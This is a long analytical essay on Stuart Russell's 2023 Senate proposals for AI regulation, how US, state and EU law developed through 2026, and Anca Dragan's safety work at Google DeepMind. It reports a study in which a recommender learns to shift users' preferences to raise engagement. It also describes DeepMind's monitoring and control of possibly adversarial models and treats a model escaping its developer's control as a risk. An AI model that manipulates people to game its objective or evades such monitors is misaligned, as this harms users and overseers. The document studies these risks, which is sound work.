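Russell wanted people to have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. Short passages of machine-written text are hard to identify because they carry few signs of their origin. He described a scheme from the Global Partnership on AI in which developers keep an encrypted store of everything their models write. A platform could check an uploaded passage against the store without revealing private information. He also called for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people.

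Russell proposed a new federal agency to make the detailed rules. He argued that Congress could not keep up by passing bills, and pointed to the European Union, which had to add a section on language models to its draft AI Act because nobody had considered them when drafting began. He said an agency would also bring expertise into government and let the United States take a unified position in negotiations abroad. He also wanted an international coordinating body, perhaps like those for nuclear energy or civil aviation, and saw merit in a shared research organisation modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

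His most ambitious proposal dealt with people who ignore the rules. Computers now run almost any program that has not been identified as malicious, and Russell wanted them to run only programs shown to be safe. At first, the chip could check for a cryptographic signature from an authorised producer, much as web browsers already do. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof that it has the required safety properties. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical. Computer scientists have known how to do this for ordinary programs since the 1990s, under the name "proof-carrying code". The scheme would depend on chip factories, which cost tens of billions of dollars and belong to very few companies, so a criminal group could not easily make its own unrestricted hardware. Russell admitted that the switch would be "a huge lift" for governments,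 industry and users.

### The senators' questions and the witnesses' differences

The senators spent much of the hearing on more immediate problems. Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election, and Amy Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and phone scams that imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic and asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of chips. He also read out a report that workers in Kenya had earned as little as $1.46 an hour screening violent and abusive material for ChatGPT.

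All three witnesses supported compulsory reporting of serious incidents and some way of recalling unsafe systems. They disagreed mostly about priorities.

| | Russell | Bengio | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should regulate | A new agency | A single new agency, able to adapt quickly | A new agency or existing ones, provided they act fast |
| Main request | Remove systems that behave unacceptably | Spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable | Test and audit models before release |
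| Open models | Consider liability for those who release them | Stop releasing more of the largest ones | Limited risk so far, but a dangerous direction |
| Timing | Very difficult to predict | Human-level AI in a few years to a few decades | Serious biological misuse possible in two to three years |

Amodei and Russell's most important difference was over what should count as evidence of safety. Amodei wanted every new model to pass a battery of tests, but said that the science of testing was in its infancy and that without better measurement, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". Russell preferred mathematical guarantees to best efforts. These offered more assurance but depended on research nobody had done, while a government could start on Amodei's approach at once. In practice, Russell's recall rule would apply after a system misbehaved, whereas Amodei hoped to catch most failures beforehand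 and keep recalls for cases where the tests had been wrong.

Russell was also less alarmed about China than Hawley was. He had visited a month earlier and thought Americans slightly overstated the threat, because Chinese laboratories were mostly building weaker copies of American systems. Blumenthal told the witnesses that he did not think a pause in AI development would happen.

### The December forum statement

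On 6 December 2023, Russell submitted a shorter statement to a Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) left out most of the July list and focused on the burden of proof. Russell now asked for proofs, before release, that a system would not cross certain red lines. These red lines, which included disclosing classified information, were largely the July prohibitions.

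He also addressed open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Citing testimony to the British House of Lords, he wrote that a Russian disinformation campaign that cost about $20 million in 2016 would now cost closer to $1,000. He repeated the Ditchley demand that a shutdown apply to every copy, and added that each copy of an open model would have to register itself and carry code that lets a regulator terminate it.

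The main objection to this is in Russell's own statement, where he wrote that it is "trivially easy" to strip the safety training from an open model. Someone who can do that can probably delete the termination code too. The requirement would therefore restrain only careful users, not the people it was meant for, unless computers refused to run altered copies. So it depends on the hardware scheme from July, which would take years to reach most machines and would not affect chips people already own.

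### Objections to licensing and to proof

Blumenthal himself warned that a licensing agency might become captive to the industry it regulates, as agencies often do. He proposed letting injured people sue as well, and the witnesses nodded. Hawley feared a world in which two or three corporations control AI and become "governments unto themselves". Licensing could bring that closer if only the largest companies can afford to comply. Russell's comparison with restaurants partly answers this worry, because registration costs little, but AI developers, unlike restaurants, would have to supply evidence that nobody knows how to produce.

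The rule against defamation shows how strict the proposals were. By July 2023, ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment case against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Requiring proof that a chatbot would never do this again would probably have taken every major chatbot off the market. Russell told the senators that there is no real trade-off between safety and innovation, because a system that harms people "is simply not good AI". This avoids the question, because many people found the same chatbots useful. His better reply was about incentives. According to FedScoop's *Billions flooding into private AI creation poses regulatory challenge, lawmakers told* (2023), he said that roughly $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups and that no agency could match it. The threat of removal would make companies spend some of that money on safety.

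Enforcement is another weak point. Blumenthal had seen consumers ignore recalls when he was a state attorney general, and Russell estimated that companies break the federal ban on unwanted sales calls hundreds of billions of times a year. Recalls should work better for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can change it or cut off access for everyone. Amodei pointed out that nobody can do this with a model once people have downloaded it.

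A deeper problem with proof-based safety is that a proof covers only what someone has stated precisely. "This program cannot send data to another computer" is a claim about software, and engineers might prove it about the system that confines a model without understanding the model at all. "This model will never defame anyone" depends on facts about real people and on how readers will understand a sentence, and no formal statement of it exists to prove. Russell treated his red lines alike, although they differ a great deal in how provable they are.

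Russell acknowledged in a footnote that assistance games, CHAI's own approach, were far from developed enough to serve as a required template. He also noted that the field that proves software correct had little overlap with AI. He argued that standards can rise as understanding improves, telling Blumenthal that nuclear regulators once accepted designs expected to suffer a major core accident every 10,000 years and that the figure is now ten million years. These figures are limits on probability, based on engineering knowledge, not proofs that an accident cannot happen. The precedent therefore supports requiring developers to estimate a risk and keep it below a limit, a more achievable demand than the one he made in December.

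### Russell's technical claims, three years on

Russell told the Senate that language models were probably one part of what AGI would require, and that several other parts were missing. The models could not reliably add long numbers, despite millions of examples in their training data. They had no memory beyond the text in front of them. They also could not deliberate, because the input passed through a fixed number of layers to produce an answer, however hard the question was.

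The first claim no longer matters much, since a model that can write and run a program can add numbers of any length. The third was accurate about a single pass through the network, but developers found a way around that limit. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, write out their working at length before they answer. Each new word brings another pass, and the text already written serves as memory, so a harder question can get more computation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that the pace of frontier progress on an index combining many benchmarks roughly doubled around the time these models appeared.

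In November 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that within four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by one of its internal models, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. Computer proof checkers confirmed a formal version.

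Russell listed three breakthroughs that AGI still required: a consistent internal model of the world, cumulative learning and discovery, and planning over long periods. Systems built on language models have made large advances on long-term planning and some on cumulative learning and discovery. He expected the answers to draw on ideas developed mostly outside deep learning, which looks wrong so far. But he warned against complacency, because many groups were working on these weaknesses. He also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

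His claim that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI has held up better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, though he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

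That doesn't fully vindicate Russell, because the two causes are hard to separate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, the same technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Without the larger computers, much of the algorithmic progress would have been worth less. Since no laboratory relied on scale alone, nobody has really tested what it would do.

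### The law by the end of 2026

No federal agency licenses AI developers in the United States. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

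The states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens that deadline to 72 hours, and the state has already opened a register of large developers under it, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will make Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws bring registration and incident reporting close to what Russell asked for, but none requires developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

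The European Union's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, comes closest to what Russell proposed. It requires providers to let people know when they are dealing with a machine, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can have such a model withdrawn from the market. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, a human overseer must be able to stop the system, but this falls short of the duty Russell proposed to terminate every copy. None of these laws includes anything like his scheme for chips that check software before running it.

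Kaplan's figures also create a problem for laws that use training compute to identify dangerous models, as Russell's suggestion of registering large training runs would. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A reply in the thread pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models, so the strongest may still exceed the threshold.

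Amodei, who in 2023 had no preference about which body should run the tests, now wants the government to have much stronger powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

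Amodei's plan goes beyond Russell's 2023 proposals in covering models still under development. Russell's proposals dealt mainly with systems on the market or about to reach it, but a dangerous model could do harm inside a laboratory before anyone tried to sell it. However, Russell's rule puts the burden of proof on developers, who may not release a system unless they can demonstrate that it is safe. Under Amodei's plan, development continues unless the government finds a risk unacceptable.

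An earlier Anthropic draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so defamation would not count. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

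*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to work with them.

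## Anca Dragan's move to Google DeepMind

In *Optimized Misalignment* (2023), a talk dated 9 December, Dragan announced that she was taking leave from Berkeley to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The talk came three days after Russell's statement to the Senate forum, and Google DeepMind was one of the companies he wanted governments to regulate. Dragan had worked on alignment as a professor for eight years, at first through robots, and thought that growing capabilities made it time to contribute in industry as well. The press reported the appointment in February 2024.

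### Learning what people want

When Dragan started in robotics, robots could barely pick things up, and nobody worried much about giving them the wrong goal. By the time DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, machines were becoming good at pursuing objectives, and she grew concerned about how people would specify those objectives. In an October 2023 talk at Berkeley, she used the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* as an example of this problem, as Brown reported in *AI agents that do what we want*. The broom floods the room because the spell doesn't include when to stop pouring water.

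Dragan's laboratory took the same approach as assistance games, treating people's words and actions as evidence of what they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell treated even the reward functions people write down as such evidence. Around 2015, Dorsa Sadigh and others asked people which of two behaviours was better and learned a reward function from the answers. According to Dragan, this method later became known as RLHF.

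All these methods need a "human model", a formula that connects a person's feedback to the reward behind it. The usual formula, which Skalse and colleagues analysed, assumes that people mostly pick the better option but sometimes slip at random. Dragan called it useful but "completely wrong", and said her group had shown that even a tiny error in the human model, in just the wrong place, can ruin the learned reward. Under the usual formula with β set to 1, someone who picks A over B 99% of the time must value A about 4.6 points more. If they pick A 99.99% of the time, the gap is 9.2, so an error of less than one percentage point about the person's behaviour doubles the inferred gap.

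The group also found a condition under which a better human model guarantees a better reward model. The probability of the person's behaviour must be log-concave in the reward's parameters, which roughly means that only one region of possible rewards explains the behaviour well. Dragan thought this was probably not true of people, "but almost". She admitted she had made little progress on modelling people and hoped that large models' understanding of human behaviour would help.

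### A recommender that changes its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell and Hadfield-Menell, studied the problem that a machine may alter the preferences it is supposed to serve. They represented a user's preferences and each item of content as lists of numbers, and measured engagement by how well the two matched. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content suits them or because people who hold them engage more strongly.

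Suppose a user's current tastes yield 2 units of engagement per session, and a taste for angry political videos would yield 5. A recommender that optimises only the present session serves the current tastes and gets 20 units over ten sessions. One that plans ahead might get no engagement for three sessions while it cultivates the new taste, then get 5 units in each of the other seven, for a total of 35. Maximising long-term engagement therefore favours manipulation, even if nobody programs the recommender to manipulate anyone, because that measure gives no weight to the tastes the user started with.

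Carroll and colleagues wanted developers to detect this before releasing a recommender. They trained a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders had offered and what users chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences, and an assumed formula for how people choose converts that estimate into a predicted choice, which the researchers can check against the real one. To test a new recommender, they use the network to simulate a user's response to each offer, adding each simulated choice to the history before the next offer.

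They then needed a way to decide which changes were bad. Since people's tastes also change for good reasons, the researchers picked two baselines they considered fairly safe: the user's initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that made random offers. They trained a penalised recommender to maximise

E(current) + ν₁E(initial) + ν₂E(natural)

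where each E values the items the user chose by one set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the two baselines. The experiments gave all three terms equal weight.

The users were also simulated. Their preferences were directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were at two other points on the circle, so a recommender could earn more engagement there. The table gives average totals when the researchers trained and scored each recommender on the true simulated users.

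| Value of chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement and drove users towards one spot on the circle. Judged by their original tastes, the value of what they ended up choosing was slightly negative. The short-sighted recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree. The penalty largely fixed the problem but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this reduction slight, but it is about 30%, which would matter to a company that depends on advertising. The penalised recommender's high sum is also less impressive than it looks, because it was trained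 to maximise that sum.

In practice, a developer could train and test recommenders only on the learned network. When the researchers trained recommenders this way, the penalised one still scored 15.52 with the true users, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. Tests on the network ranked the two correctly but gave the unpenalised one a score of 7.17, more than twice its real score. The method therefore looks better suited to choosing between two recommenders than to certifying that one is safe.

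Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation that rewards manipulation. Their results show that a recommender can learn to shift its users' preferences, but not how often real platforms do this, which the researchers said nobody had yet measured. The simulation also left out the beliefs about the world that partly shape real people's tastes, and the method depends on a reasonable formula for how people choose. The penalty is also crude, because it would count against a recommender that introduced someone to chess.

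### The new post

According to the Future of Life Institute's undated profile *Anca Dragan*, she was "highly skeptical" that anyone could extrapolate current progress to general AI soon, but she worried that even narrow tools could have catastrophic side effects for society. By April 2025 she was more open to a short timeline. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years". The wording is cautious, and they defined AGI as matching people at most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than Russell's, but the emphasis has clearly changed from her earlier skepticism.

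Her job at Google covered both current models and their successors. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described an AI Safety and Alignment organisation made up of three groups. Gemini Safety handled safety training for the current Gemini models, the smaller Voices of All in Alignment worked on accommodating different values and viewpoints, and the AGI Safety and Alignment team worked on existential risk. The AGI team had grown out of DeepMind's existing safety group, so Dragan took over work that was well under way. By its own figures, the team grew 39% in 2023 and another 37% in 2024 before the summary was written, nearly doubling in size overall.

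When Dragan left, a couple of students remained in her Berkeley laboratory, and she did not say in the announcement who would supervise them. Several of her earlier students were already professors, including Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Jaime Fisac at Princeton. Dragan's biography on Underline, a conference-talk site, describes her as an associate professor on leave. She was still leading the work at Google, as a vice-president, when she signed the employees' letter on pacing AI in July 2026.

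### What the teams produced

In May 2024 Google published its Frontier Safety Framework, a procedure for testing whether a model is approaching "critical capability levels" at which it could cause severe harm, and for responding if it is. Critics pointed out that the first version contained no commitments. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan agreed, explaining that the science was at an early stage, and argued that getting the work done was what mattered. They thought their tests of Gemini 1.5 could "rule out extreme risk with high confidence". That month, Helen King, Google DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, said that methods for evaluating models that handle images and sound as well as text had not matured (Albergotti, 2024, *Inside Google DeepMind's effort to understand its own creations*).

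Later versions were stronger. The second specified the security measures and other safeguards Google would expect at each level, and made Google the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework, according to Shah and Farquhar (2026) in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. The third added harmful manipulation, which is related to the problem in the recommender study.

The research had mixed results. One major effort was "amplified oversight", which aims to help a supervisor judge a system's output almost as well as someone who understood all the system's reasons for it. In one version, two AI systems debate while a weaker one judges. On tasks where the debaters had no more information than the judge, weak judges did no better with the debate than without it. The team also built sparse autoencoders to find readable features inside models, but these tools mostly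 failed on practical tasks, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. Probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, worked well enough for Google to build them into Gemini's defences against misuse.

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. According to Fortune (2025), the 145-page paper sorts risks into four categories but does not specify how AGI might cause human extinction. According to PM Global's *Google DeepMinds Responsible Path to AGI* (2025), the plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, with two layers of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that behaves well, using better oversight and training for robustness, and then add monitoring and controls in case that fails.

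The first layer has much in common with CHAI's work. For example, Shah and Farquhar describe MONA, a training method in which an agent optimises only its next step while an overseer judges whether that step will be useful later. An agent trained this way has no incentive to set up a trick over several steps, just as the short-sighted recommender had less to gain from reshaping its users. Dragan connected her Berkeley research to Gemini in a 2025 lecture, *What to optimize for*. Its abstract calls the choice of objective a "deeper and harder question" than how to pursue it.

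The second layer is much further from CHAI's approach. In the off-switch game, a well-designed robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off, whereas Google's plan treats the model as a possible adversary. Google's monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and the team is preparing for models whose reasoning nobody can read. Some of the work on debate includes theorems, but Google's case for releasing a model rests on tests and safeguards rather than the proof Russell wanted developers to provide.

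### Whether to work inside a company

The best argument for joining an AI company is access. Shah and Farquhar note that adding probes to Gemini was complex because the probes touch many parts of Google's infrastructure, and no outsider could have done it. Their team used to avoid work on current models, which seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now thinks today's models are similar enough to those that will speed up AI research that progress on current models will carry over, which makes access more valuable. Albergotti added that management has a commercial reason to support safety work, because customers want reliable models. That reason applies to safety measures that make a product better, but it gives a company little reason to accept ones that lose it business.

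Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, ran into that limit. He resigned after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published that July, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company. He sent Demis Hassabis a proposal for limits on government contracts. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and Turner says it stalled there until Google signed, although senior managers had insisted that the company would not sign.

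Turner's account suggests that a safety team has the least influence over decisions made above it, including who may use the model and for what. But it is one person's account of a contract dispute, and it does not show that Google ignores its researchers on how to train or test a model. The Pentagon might also have refused his terms, an objection he anticipates.

Google's view of where such teams belong has changed. In April 2024 it moved its Responsible AI researchers into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026 it decided to move DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people out again, into the department that runs lobbying and public policy. This team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff objected that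 they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The news aggregator 0dev reported that teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security were to stay in DeepMind, so the move seems not to have affected Dragan's organisation.

Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement, also stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive that month (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Researchers who depend on a sympathetic executive can lose that support even if the company's written policy doesn't change.

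Working outside also has limits. Turner had tried to rally prominent researchers at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where he spoke to Bengio and Russell. He was so disappointed that he called the association the "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI". Geoffrey Irving had a better experience. In December 2023, the month Dragan announced her move, he left DeepMind for what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Reflections on AISI*, he credits the institute with sharpening the discussion of AI risks inside the British government and its partners. He is now leaving the institute, for family reasons, to start an alignment research non-profit.
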